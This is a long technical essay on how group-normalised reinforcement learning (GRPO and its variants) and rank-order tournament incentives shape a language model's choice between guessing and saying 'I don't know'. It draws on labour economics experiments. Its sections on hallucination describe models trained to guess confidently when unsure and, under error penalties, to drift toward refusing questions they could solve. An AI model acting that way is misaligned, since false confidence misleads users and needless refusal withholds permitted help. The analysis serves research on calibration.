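# How rewards based on relative standing within a group affect an AI model's honesty about uncertainty

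## How training by comparison works, and what honest abstention requires

Group-normalised training is a kind of reinforcement learning for language models. The trainer has a model answer the same question several times, scores each answer, and adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Developers use it mostly where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, coding and tool use.

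The effect of training by comparison on honesty about uncertainty is separate from its effect on accuracy. A model that does not know an answer can admit it or guess, and training strengthens one habit or the other. When training strengthens guessing, the cause may be the reward, which perhaps gives no credit for "I don't know", or the comparison, which replaces each answer's own reward with its standing in the group. These two causes are easy to confuse, but they need different fixes.

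### From a reward to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token), and through these to every complete answer. To change these probabilities by reinforcement learning, the trainer samples an answer from the model and gives it a numerical score, the reward, using either a checking program or a second model that imitates human judgements. The trainer then shifts the model's parameters in the direction that makes the answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. This is REINFORCE, the most basic method of its kind. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that REINFORCE suits language models well if the entire answer is treated as a single action, since the reward arrives only when the answer is complete.

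Training on raw rewards produces noisy updates. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, REINFORCE strengthens the right answers it happens to sample and makes no update for wrong ones, and a lucky answer to an easy question counts as much as a real success on a hard one. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, a number that does not depend on the answer being scored, reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. The result estimates the answer's advantage, which determines how much training strengthens the answer (if positive) or weakens it (if negative). A good baseline is the model's expected reward on that question.

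For years the standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), took this expectation from a value model, a second network that learns during training to predict the reward. This uses a lot of memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), adds that the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO drops the value model. The trainer instead samples a group of answers to one question (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments) and uses their average reward as the baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, with enough samples, this average estimates the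 same expected reward that the value model had to learn. The comparison was therefore introduced to reduce hardware requirements, not to make answers compete.

### Three formulas and one group

Let r be an answer's reward, m the average reward of its group, s the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and m′ the average reward of the other answers in the group. Three methods differ only in how they combine these numbers. For example, if a group has eight answers to one question, three right (reward 1) and five wrong (reward 0), then m is 3/8, or 0.375, and s is √(3 × 5)/8, or about 0.484. For a right answer m′ is 2/7, and for a wrong one it is 3/7.

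| Method | Advantage | Each of the three right answers | Each of the five wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (r − m) / s | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Dr. GRPO | r − m | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| RLOO | r − m′ | +0.714 | −0.429 |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) leaves an answer's own reward out of its baseline because a baseline must not depend on the answer being scored. Ahmadian and colleagues, who brought the estimator to language models, credit it to work by Kool and others in 2019. Dr. GRPO subtracts the full group average, which includes the answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this gives exactly the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In the table the factor is 7/8. A slightly higher learning rate cancels it, so Dr. GRPO and RLOO are the same method as far as the advantage goes.

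Dividing by s roughly doubles every advantage in this group. If only one of the eight answers had been right, s would have been 0.331 and the division would have tripled them. The multiplier therefore depends on how evenly the group splits between right and wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), calls this a question-level difficulty bias, because questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right receive extra weight. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and a second one, by answer length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones.

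If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero under all three formulas, so the model learns nothing from that group, whether the answers were all right or all wrong.

GRPO is still the default in 2026. Bay and Yearick call it the "workhorse" of training with checkable rewards and give 8 or 16 as the conventional group sizes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses it with groups of eight to train a travel-planning agent, and *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) uses it for a research agent. GRPO also has many variants. *APPO* (2026) lists several, including DAPO from ByteDance, which resamples to avoid unanimous groups, and CISPO from the MiniMax-M1 project, which changes how the trainer limits the size of an update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as fixes for GRPO's known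 faults.

A team that measures only accuracy may see little reason to prefer either standard GRPO or Dr. GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares them on school arithmetic, using a model with one billion parameters. After 80 training steps, standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526, and Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs. The average gap between the methods was no larger than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs. The test was short, though, and the model was small.

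### When "I don't know" is the right reply

Abstention means replying "I don't know", or something equivalent, instead of answering. Whether a model should abstain depends on its success rate q, the probability that its answer to the question would be right. A question is hard for a given model when q is low.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model can also be calibrated in what it does, without stating any number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "behavioral calibration" to mean answering when the chance of being right exceeds a set target and abstaining otherwise. An auditor can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets.

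To abstain honestly, a model therefore needs some usable signal of its own q and a rule for acting on that signal. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which suggests they may have such a signal. The rule for when to abstain has to come from the payoffs.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ, and abstention earns 0. A model that answers is right with probability q and wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected reward is

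q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds zero, which happens when q > λ/(1 + λ), the intended threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule, often called Chow's rule, to a 1970 paper by Chow. The next table gives the threshold for several penalties, with the expected reward for answering a question of middling difficulty (q = 0.6) and an easy one (q = 0.9).

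| Penalty λ | Intended threshold | Expected reward at q = 0.6 | Expected reward at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −1.20 | +0.45 |

Solving the formula for the penalty gives t/(1 − t), where t is the desired threshold. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The later version of the paper has the right figure.

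A trainer can also leave the reward for errors at 0 and give a reward of t for abstaining. The threshold is the same, because these rewards are those of the penalty version, scaled down and shifted by a constant. GRPO computes identical advantages from either version, since subtracting the average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Under Dr. GRPO and RLOO, the updates are multiplied by 1 − t, so at a threshold of 0.75 they fall to a quarter of their size unless the trainer raises the learning rate.

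### Grading that pays for guesses

The first row of the table, λ = 0, is the common case. The expected reward for answering is then q and the reward for abstaining is 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, and never worse. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so it has an expected reward of about 0.003.

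None of this depends on a group. It also holds for PPO with its value model, and would hold for a student taking an exam alone. But the group of eight shows how the incentive affects the update. Suppose three answers are right, as before, four are wrong, and the eighth is "I don't know". With λ = 0, the abstention earns the same reward as an error, so it gets the same advantage, −0.375 under Dr. GRPO, and training discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as giving a false answer. Changing only the reward, by setting λ = 1, lowers the group's average reward to −1/8. The right answers then get an advantage of +1.125, the wrong ones −0.875 and the abstention +0.125. The model was right in three of the seven attempts where it gave an answer, which is below the intended threshold of one half, and training now encourages the abstention.

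Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic in a general, two-part account of why language models make false statements. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model that fits the distribution of its training text well must produce some falsehoods, even if the text contains no errors, because producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. The problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

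The second half of the 2025 paper argues that the falsehoods survive all later training because of how benchmarks are graded. Of the ten prominent benchmarks it examines, nine mark each answer (or each part of it) right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers choose models, data and methods by such scores, so on this account they favour models that guess over models that abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini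 abstained often and made far fewer errors.

They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. They tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models of late 2025, adding a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the precaution lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, but with a stated penalty of 1 it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions, so stating the penalty is evidently not enough to make a model act on it.

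The arithmetic itself is hardly open to dispute. What people do contest is how much it explains and whether the remedy works.

Some rival explanations trace hallucination to other sources. The System Hallucination Scale paper cites, alongside this account, a proof by Xu and others that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. The two conflict less than they seem to, because they define errors differently. Xu and others count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know", whereas for Kalai and colleagues a model that always abstains makes no errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, in which fundamental limits guarantee some errors and bad incentives add more. It also cites human raters' frequent preference for confident answers over hedged ones. This preference is also a fault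 in the reward, but penalizing wrong answers on benchmarks would not fix it.

The link from benchmarks to behaviour is also indirect. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and the SimpleQA experiment changed the instructions to finished models without retraining any of them. This objection is much weaker for group-normalised training, where the right-or-wrong grade is usually the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, place a reward for correctness alone at the overconfident end of the range they study. Such a reward is also the same whatever confidence the model reports.

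Che and colleagues accept that an error penalty gives a rational agent the right incentive, but they prove that a model learning by small steps under the same payoffs can drift towards refusing every question, including those it can still solve. This happens under certain conditions, one of which is that answering every question would lose points on average. They also find that GRPO's division can move the threshold a model learns away from the intended one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

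### Telling the reward from the comparison

If λ is 0 and the model guesses, the reward explains the guessing, and changing the advantage formula will not give the model a reason to abstain. If λ is positive and the model still guesses on questions with q below λ/(1 + λ), the reward does not explain it. The cause may be the way training turns rewards into advantages, or the model may be unable to tell its hard questions from its easy ones. Changing only the advantage formula while holding the reward fixed would test whether the formula is responsible.

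Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, did this for stated probabilities. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Every training run used the same reward, under which honest probabilities score best. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.29 with GRPO, but 0.04 with PPO, with RLOO, and with GRPO without the division. Accuracy was 0.67 or 0.68 in every case, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. RLOO also compares answers within a group, yet its predictions stayed calibrated, which points to the division rather than the subtraction as the cause. These models stated probabilities about chance events and had no option to abstain, so the result does not by itself show how the division affects a model's willingness to say "I don't know".

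Comparing rewards within a group can undermine a reward that would otherwise encourage honesty. The extreme case is a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. A narrow win therefore counts as much as a wide one, as in a rank-order tournament, where prizes depend only on the order of finish.

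## What contests decided by rank do to risk-taking

When only rank counts, a gamble that is worse on average can be the better choice if it raises the chance of finishing ahead. Economists have studied this effect in people since the early 1980s, mostly in the context of bonuses and promotions. Something similar could happen in group-normalised training, where saying "I don't know" is the safe choice and guessing is the gamble, although answers sampled from one model are only partly like contestants.

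### Effort, luck and two prizes

The standard model comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, who asked when an employer should pay workers by rank instead of by output. Each worker's output is

output = μ + ε,

where μ is the worker's average output and ε is luck, which averages zero. A worker can raise μ through effort, at a cost C(μ) that climbs more and more steeply. Two workers compete. The one with the larger output receives a prize W₁ and the other a smaller prize W₂, and the employer fixes both prizes in advance.

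Extra effort helps only when it turns a narrow loss into a win, so its value depends on how often the two workers' luck nearly cancels out. Let g(0) be the probability density of the difference in their luck at zero. If both workers are equally able and work equally hard, a small increase in μ raises the chance of winning at the rate g(0). Each then works up to the point where

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0).

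The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is what it earns on average. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Since the two workers make the same effort, each wins half the time and luck alone determines who wins. Even so, Lazear and Rosen prove that if workers care only about their expected pay, the employer can choose a gap that produces the same efficient effort as paying for each unit of output. Paying a bonus to anyone who beats a fixed standard can do the same. On their account, the choice between these schemes depends on practical matters such as measurement, and rank is often cheaper to observe than output.

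The amount of luck affects the reward for effort through g(0). If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so doubling σ halves the reward for effort, and the employer has to double the prize gap to restore it. In a footnote, Lazear and Rosen assume that workers cannot choose σ, but much of the later literature is about what happens when they can.

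### Luck that everyone shares

If paying for output works as well as paying by rank, employers need another reason to compare workers. The usual reason is a common shock, which affects all the workers' results. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, give the example of salespeople whose results depend partly on regional conditions that head office cannot see. If a bad year lowers everyone's sales by the same amount, salespeople on commission lose income through no fault of their own, but their ranking stays the same.

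Ranking workers against each other cancels out shocks they share, but it also makes each worker's pay depend on a rival's luck. When there is no common shock, the rival's result gives no information about anyone else's effort and only adds noise. Green and Stokey prove that individual contracts then always beat the best tournament. Their proof replaces any tournament with contracts that give each worker, for each level of output, the average benefit that output would have brought in the tournament. Incentives stay the same, but the rival's luck no longer affects anyone's pay. Because these workers dislike risk, the employer can pay them less.

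They also prove the converse, that the best tournament beats the best individual contracts if the common shock varies enough. For any given common shock, the tournament is also better if the group is large enough, because a worker's rank among many measures almost exactly how well that worker did apart from the shock.

In the same year, Nalebuff and Stiglitz's *Prizes and incentives* made the argument in terms of difficulty. A task that is easy for one person is probably easy for that person's rivals. A teacher who doesn't know how hard a test is cannot sensibly decide beforehand that 90 marks earn an A, but with many students, the teacher can judge the difficulty from the average mark. If shocks are normally distributed, the average output contains all the information that workers' outputs can provide about the shock they share, so a good payment scheme needs only the worker's own output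 and the average.

Comparing a worker with rivals removes the shock common to all of them but adds the rivals' luck, so it reduces noise only when the common shock varies enough. Suppose each worker's luck has a variance of 1 and the common shock has a variance of c. A worker's raw output then has a noise variance of 1 + c. Subtracting one rival's output leaves a variance of 2, which is lower only if c is above 1. Subtracting the average output of seven rivals leaves 1 + 1/7, which is lower if c is above 1/7. RLOO's baseline is an average of this kind.

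Ranking results and subtracting their average both remove a shock that moves everyone equally, but only subtraction preserves the margin between two results. Reasons to allow for a question's difficulty therefore don't automatically justify a tournament. Nalebuff and Stiglitz also found that a simple contest usually improves if a contestant must beat the opponent by some minimum gap to rank higher, which makes the ranking depend partly on the margin.

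Wu and Roe (2003) compared tournaments with fixed standards in the laboratory. Participants playing workers were generally better off under fixed standards unless the common shocks were substantial, as the theory implies. Those playing employers also tended to do better under fixed standards when the shocks were small or moderate. Effort in the tournaments appeared to fall as the common shock became more variable, which fits the theory less well, because a common shock cancels out of the ranking and should not affect effort. Perhaps people do not fully believe that the shock cancels out, or find it hard to act on this.

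### When contestants choose their own spread

Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, kept the tournament but let contestants choose the spread of their results as well as the average. The only equilibrium has too much risk and little effort. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, describe it more starkly as zero effort and infinite variance, because contestants in the model can add risk without limit or penalty.

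The reason is already present in the 1981 model. Suppose one worker's results average 1 and those of another, who has stopped working, average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The idle worker wins 24% of the time. If the idle worker can raise their standard deviation to 10, this becomes 46%, close to an even chance, without any work. The higher standard deviation also cuts the diligent worker's return on a little more effort by more than four fifths, because luck now decides nearly every comparison. Both workers therefore have reason not to make the effort.

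Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output. Low risk and high effort can then be an equilibrium, because taking more risk makes extreme results more likely, and under this rule an extremely good result loses just as an extremely bad one does. Hvide suggests that this may help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity. However, the rule no longer rewards the best result, and few people training a model to answer questions correctly would want that.

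Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025) show in *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players* that overconfident players may choose less risky strategies than rational players, and that when they do, they may also work harder. Presumably, players who expect to win on ability see less need to rely on luck.

### One point behind

The incentive to gamble is clearest for a contestant who is losing. Suppose one contestant trails another by a point with one move left. The safe move adds 0. The gamble adds 2 points with probability 0.2 and subtracts 2 otherwise, so on average it changes the score by

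0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2.

Suppose a gamble lowers a contestant's expected score but gives the trailing contestant a one-in-five chance of beating a leader who plays safe. A contestant rewarded for each point should refuse the gamble. If only rank counts and the leader plays safe, the trailing contestant does better by taking it, because playing safe would guarantee a loss.

This gamble is attractive only to someone who is behind by an amount it can make up. If the two were level, playing safe would lead to a tie, worth half a win, while the gamble would be worth only 0.2 of a win. If the gap were 3 points, even a successful gamble would fall short.

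The leader may gamble too. The next table gives the trailing contestant's chance of winning in each case. "Separate draws" means the two gambles have independent outcomes, and "same draw" means they succeed or fail together.

| Trailing contestant's move | Leader plays safe | Leader gambles, separate draws | Leader gambles, same draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gamble | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |

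When both contestants take the gamble on the same draw, each loses 1.2 points on average, but the leader always finishes one point ahead. A leader who could see the trailing contestant's choice would therefore copy it.

If the two must choose at the same moment, each has to be unpredictable, because the trailing contestant wants to differ from the leader and the leader wants to match. At equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching, the trailing contestant gambles 95% of the time when the draws are separate and 80% when they are shared. The leader gambles 24% of the time with separate draws and 20% with shared ones. Sharing the draws lowers the trailing contestant's chance of winning from 19% to 16%. Shared luck reduces gambling but does not stop it, because the leader cannot be sure of matching the rival's move.

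Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010) analyses a general version of this contest. Two players choose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy. One of them may have a lead, and the outcomes of their risky strategies may be correlated to any degree. The predicted behaviour depends crucially on both the lead and the correlation. When people played a two-person version in the laboratory, they mostly acted as predicted. According to Embrey and colleagues, the players who were behind tended to take more risk.

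Whether a tournament encourages a contestant to gamble therefore depends on whether that contestant is behind and whether the others' gambles would fail at the same time. The second condition matters for sampled answers because they can all repeat one mistaken belief.

### Frequent small gains and rare large losses

Tied contestants can also have a reason to gamble, but on a different kind of bet. A bet that adds half a point with probability 0.8 and subtracts 2 points otherwise has an average gain of zero. Against a tied rival who plays safe, it wins 80% of the time, and the size of the loss does not matter because only rank counts. Unlike the long shot in the previous example, which resembles a guess that is usually wrong, this bet resembles a guess that is usually right but loses many points when it is wrong.

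Embrey and colleagues tested bets of this kind in an experiment. Each of two players privately watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, for up to 90 seconds. A player could stop at any time and had to stop at zero. Whoever stopped at the higher number won a prize worth €1.50. Down moves were more likely than up moves, so continuing lowered the expected final number.

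If the rival stops immediately at 15, a player needs only 16 to win. Suppose the player's number falls on 52% of moves. Ignoring the time limit, a player who continues until reaching either 16 or 0 will reach 16, and win, about 89% of the time, even though the average final number is about 14.3, lower than 15. Theory therefore predicts that contestants will keep taking bets that lose on average. It also predicts that the average loss will be greatest when the downward drift is moderate, because gambling loses little on average when the drift is very slight and is too unlikely to succeed when it is steep.

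People gambled in every version of the contest, and the losses were largest at the moderate drift. But each subject also played the task alone, where stopping immediately was the best choice for anyone maximising expected utility, and they gambled there in a similar pattern. At the steepest drift, subjects were less likely to stop immediately when playing alone than when competing. At the moderate drift, there was some evidence that competing led to extra gambling for strategic reasons. Without the solo version, the experiment would have seemed to confirm the theory, and most of the gambling would have been attributed to the contest.

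In *Competition and risk-taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) studied biathlon, in which athletes alternate between cross-country skiing and rifle shooting. They used six seasons of data from 130 World Cup races in which everyone is on the course together and the first to finish wins. Skiing hard just before the last round of shooting gains time but makes it harder to shoot straight, and each miss adds 150 metres of skiing. In their data, athletes who skied one standard deviation faster over that last stretch missed 6% more shots. They therefore treat speed on that stretch as a measure of risk.

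An athlete with one rival less than five seconds ahead skied about 0.2 standard deviations faster than an athlete with nobody that close in front. A rival equally close behind had about a quarter of that effect. This matches the study's model, in which contestants take more risk when they have more rivals and closer ones. The gamble here is to risk an occasional penalty for a small gain in time, which is useful only when someone is within reach. The result therefore need not conflict with the idea that people gamble when they are far behind.

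The effect is small in practice. At the men's mass start of the 2017 world championships, 0.2 standard deviations came to a little over half a second. At that race's average of 0.63 misses, the 6% figure implies fewer than one additional miss per hundred visits to the range. The athletes' positions were also not random, and someone with a rival just ahead may ski faster by following in the slipstream. The paper argues against this explanation because the effect was stronger on the fourth lap than on the third, and a slipstream should help equally on both. Accounting for the athletes' attitudes to risk, as measured in a survey, did not change the main results.

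### How many contestants, and how many prizes

The designer of a contest decides how many people compete and how many of them win. Gaba and others (2004) showed that when all prizes are identical, everyone takes as much risk as possible if fewer than half of the contestants win, and nobody takes any if more than half win. The rule assumes that contestants' results are spread symmetrically around their average. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule as a point of comparison.

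Fang and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their contestants can choose any distribution of non-negative results with a fixed average, so taking more risk doesn't change their average performance. In equilibrium, the expected prize must rise linearly with performance up to some ceiling, because any bend in the line would give contestants a reason to shift their results. When all the prizes are identical, this is enough to calculate the distribution of results exactly.

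| Contest | Standard deviation, as a multiple of the average result | Share of results above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 contestants, 1 winner | 0.58 | 50% |
| 8 contestants, 1 winner | 1.81 | 26% |
| 8 contestants, 7 winners | 0.26 | 74% |

With eight contestants and one prize, most results are poor and a few are very good. If only the worst of the eight goes without a prize, most results are slightly above average and a few are very bad. Adding contestants increases risk when the number of prizes stays the same, but a large group does not by itself lead to extreme risk-taking. Group-normalised training does not set a fixed number of winners, so the row for eight contestants and one winner should not be used to represent a group of eight sampled answers.

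An experiment tested the theory with a computer tool that let subjects draw the distribution of results they wanted. Subjects mostly responded as predicted. Concentrating the prizes at the top increased both the spread and the share of rare high results, and so did adding contestants without adding winners. The theory also predicted a wider spread when the numbers of contestants and winners grew in proportion, but the experiment found no evidence of this. Results did cluster around a few levels, as the theory implies.

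In experiments by Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015), many subjects took risks that could not help them whatever their rivals did, and they took more of these risks as play went on. They took significantly fewer when there were fewer contestants, or when they weren't told what the previous winner had chosen. A winner's choice in one round strongly affected how much risk the others took in the next. The winner of a risky contest is often someone whose gamble happened to succeed, so people who copy winners will learn to gamble even if gambling is a mistake.

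### Contests that did not raise risk-taking

*Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) studied professional football teams that meet in two stages, and found no extra risk-taking by the trailing team. Theory predicts it because a team that is behind in the second stage has little to lose from taking chances. The study also did not find the predicted advantage for the leading team, which should have had more reason to make an effort. It was a natural experiment with randomised conditions, which avoids the worry in biathlon that athletes who end up close together may differ in other ways.

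The other counterexample is a laboratory study of 400 students, whose task is unusually close to deciding when one knows enough to answer. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, showed each student 15 face-down cards and asked whether most were red or green. Students could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before answering. They had 100 turns for each block of questions, so turning over fewer cards per question let them answer more questions, but on weaker evidence. Each right answer added a point and each wrong one subtracted one.

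Some students earned $1.50 a point. Others were in groups of five and earned $2.50 a point if they came first, $0.50 if they came last, and $1.50 otherwise. Under each pay scheme, some students saw the other group members' scores, their average number of cards turned, or both, and the rest saw neither.

Among students who saw nothing about the others, those paid by rank were more careful, giving 1.15 fewer answers per block than those paid at the flat rate (a typical total was about 13). Among students who saw some information about the others, those paid by rank gave about one more answer. The experimenters found no robust effect of competition when they pooled all the students.

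The first of these numbers should be treated with some caution, because it comes from 45 students under each kind of pay and is significant only at the 10% level. The experimenters calculated that turning over just five cards, the riskiest choice, gave the best expected score under ordinary pay and was also the equilibrium under competition, so in theory competition should have made no difference. Playing safe was therefore the mistake here, the reverse of Hvide's case. The penalty for coming last was also as large as the reward for coming first, which gave students a reason for caution that a single top prize would not.

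The reversal when students could see one another is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with an earlier experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy that Brookins and colleagues cite. In that experiment, more frequent feedback made people more cautious under ordinary pay and less cautious under competition. Field studies of fund managers are less consistent. In one, managers whose funds were below the industry average at mid-year took on more risk, while in another the leading managers did.

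In the card experiment, among students who saw only scores, those paid by rank gave roughly 0.3 to 0.5 more answers for each point by which they trailed the group's leader, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. Those paid at the flat rate showed no such response. Information may matter because people must know they are behind before they can take more risks in response. An AI model generates each answer without information about the rest of the group, and only the training algorithm has access to all the scores.

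## Deciding whether a training objective is a contest

Training can compare answers within a group without being a contest. Whether it is one depends on the reward function and the advantage formula, which anyone with the training code can check. The first test is to replace one answer in a scored group and score the group again. If the other answers' rewards change, training is a contest. If they stay the same, the next step is to check whether the advantage formula divides by the spread of the rewards.

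| Does an answer's reward depend on the other answers? | Advantage formula | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| No | Subtracts the average | A higher expected reward, so there is no contest |
| No | Subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation | A mixture of reward and rank, or rank alone in a group of two |
| Yes | Either | Doing better than the rest of the group |

### Subtracting the average

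A short derivation shows why subtracting the average is harmless when each reward depends only on its own answer. Let r be the answer's reward, and let u be the direction to move the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. Averaged over the model's answers, r × u is the true gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The average of u alone is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so they can't all rise at once.

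RLOO multiplies u by r − m′, where m′ is the average reward of the other answers. The model samples those answers independently, so the average of m′ × u is the average of m′ times the average of u, which is zero. Only the true gradient remains. Mean-centring subtracts the full group average m instead. Since m = (r + (G − 1)m′)/G,

r − m = ((G − 1)/G) × (r − m′).

The expected update is therefore (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) and *Le Critique* (2026) both treat this constant as harmless, because it only rescales the advantages.

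Mean-centring rewards within a group doesn't make training a contest. An answer gets a lower advantage when the rest of its group does well, but its content doesn't affect the other answers' rewards. Averaged over many groups, those rewards don't favour any particular kind of answer. Mean-centring reduces noise without changing the incentives, so guessing is still worthwhile only above the intended confidence threshold.

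*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that group-based advantages tend to be too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones, but only for groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose the success rate is 0.1 and the group has eight answers. If at least one is right, the group's average is at least 0.125, so every advantage is too low. If all eight are wrong, each answer gets an advantage of 0 when −0.1 would be accurate, which is too high. Across all groups, these errors cancel, except that an answer's advantage averages 7/8 of its accurate value.

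Some trainers discard unanimous groups and sample new ones. This doesn't change the direction of a question's average update either, because unanimous groups contribute nothing to it, but it does change how much the question counts. In groups of eight, a question with a success rate of 0.1 gets about 1.8 times its former weight, while one with a success rate of 0.5 gets almost no extra weight.

### Dividing by the spread

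*ViRA* (2026) classes both RLOO and mean-centring as unbiased, but points out that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, because the standard deviation depends on every answer in the group, including the one being scored.

In a group of two, the average lies halfway between the two rewards, so each reward is one standard deviation away from it. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives +1 for the higher reward and −1 for the lower, however large the gap between them. This is Lazear and Rosen's two-player tournament with prizes of +1 and −1.

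Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, leaving aside the penalty for drifting from a reference model, training then maximises the probability that a newly sampled answer beats one from the previous version of the model, minus the probability that it loses. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which explicitly sets training up as a two-player game, uses the same objective apart from constants.

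Vojnovic and Yun find that for very large groups, the objective for each question becomes the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of rewards on that question. All answers to the question share this divisor, so the division no longer favours one kind of answer over another and only changes how much each question counts.

In practice, group sizes fall between these extremes, and the effect depends on how rare a kind of answer is within its group. If all but one of the answers in a group of G earn the same reward, the remaining answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if its reward is higher and −√(G − 1) if it is lower, regardless of the size of the difference. In a group of eight, a lone "I don't know" among seven equally scored answers gets either +2.65 or −2.65, and so does a lone guess among seven abstentions. Rare kinds of answer are therefore scored much as they would be in a rank-order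 tournament, even when the group is fairly large.

Rewards with only two possible values are an exception. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every gap between unequal rewards is the same size, so the division removes no information about size. On any single question, training still pushes towards more right answers. Once the trainer adds abstention and a penalty for errors, the three possible rewards are separated by two gaps of different sizes, and the division can shift the confidence threshold the model learns for answering.

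### When the reward depends on the other answers

Trainers often want a model to give varied answers, so they add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. The derivation above then fails because the other answers' rewards depend on the answer being scored. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues prove the result that replaces it.

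They separate an answer's own value from its effect on its groupmates, which they call its externality. An answer's own value is its expected reward, averaged over the groups it might appear in. Its externality is the total expected reward of the other answers, given that this answer is in the group. For an ordinary reward, the externality is the same for every answer, so it cancels out when answers are compared.

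If the trainer wants to raise the whole group's reward, the correct update strengthens answers according to

own value + effect on groupmates.

But mean-centring subtracts the groupmates' average reward, which on average is the effect on groupmates divided by G − 1. The update therefore strengthens answers according to

own value − (effect on groupmates)/(G − 1).

An answer gains advantage by lowering the rewards of the other answers in its group and loses advantage by raising them. The advantages add up to zero across the group, as in any contest where one side's gain is another's loss.

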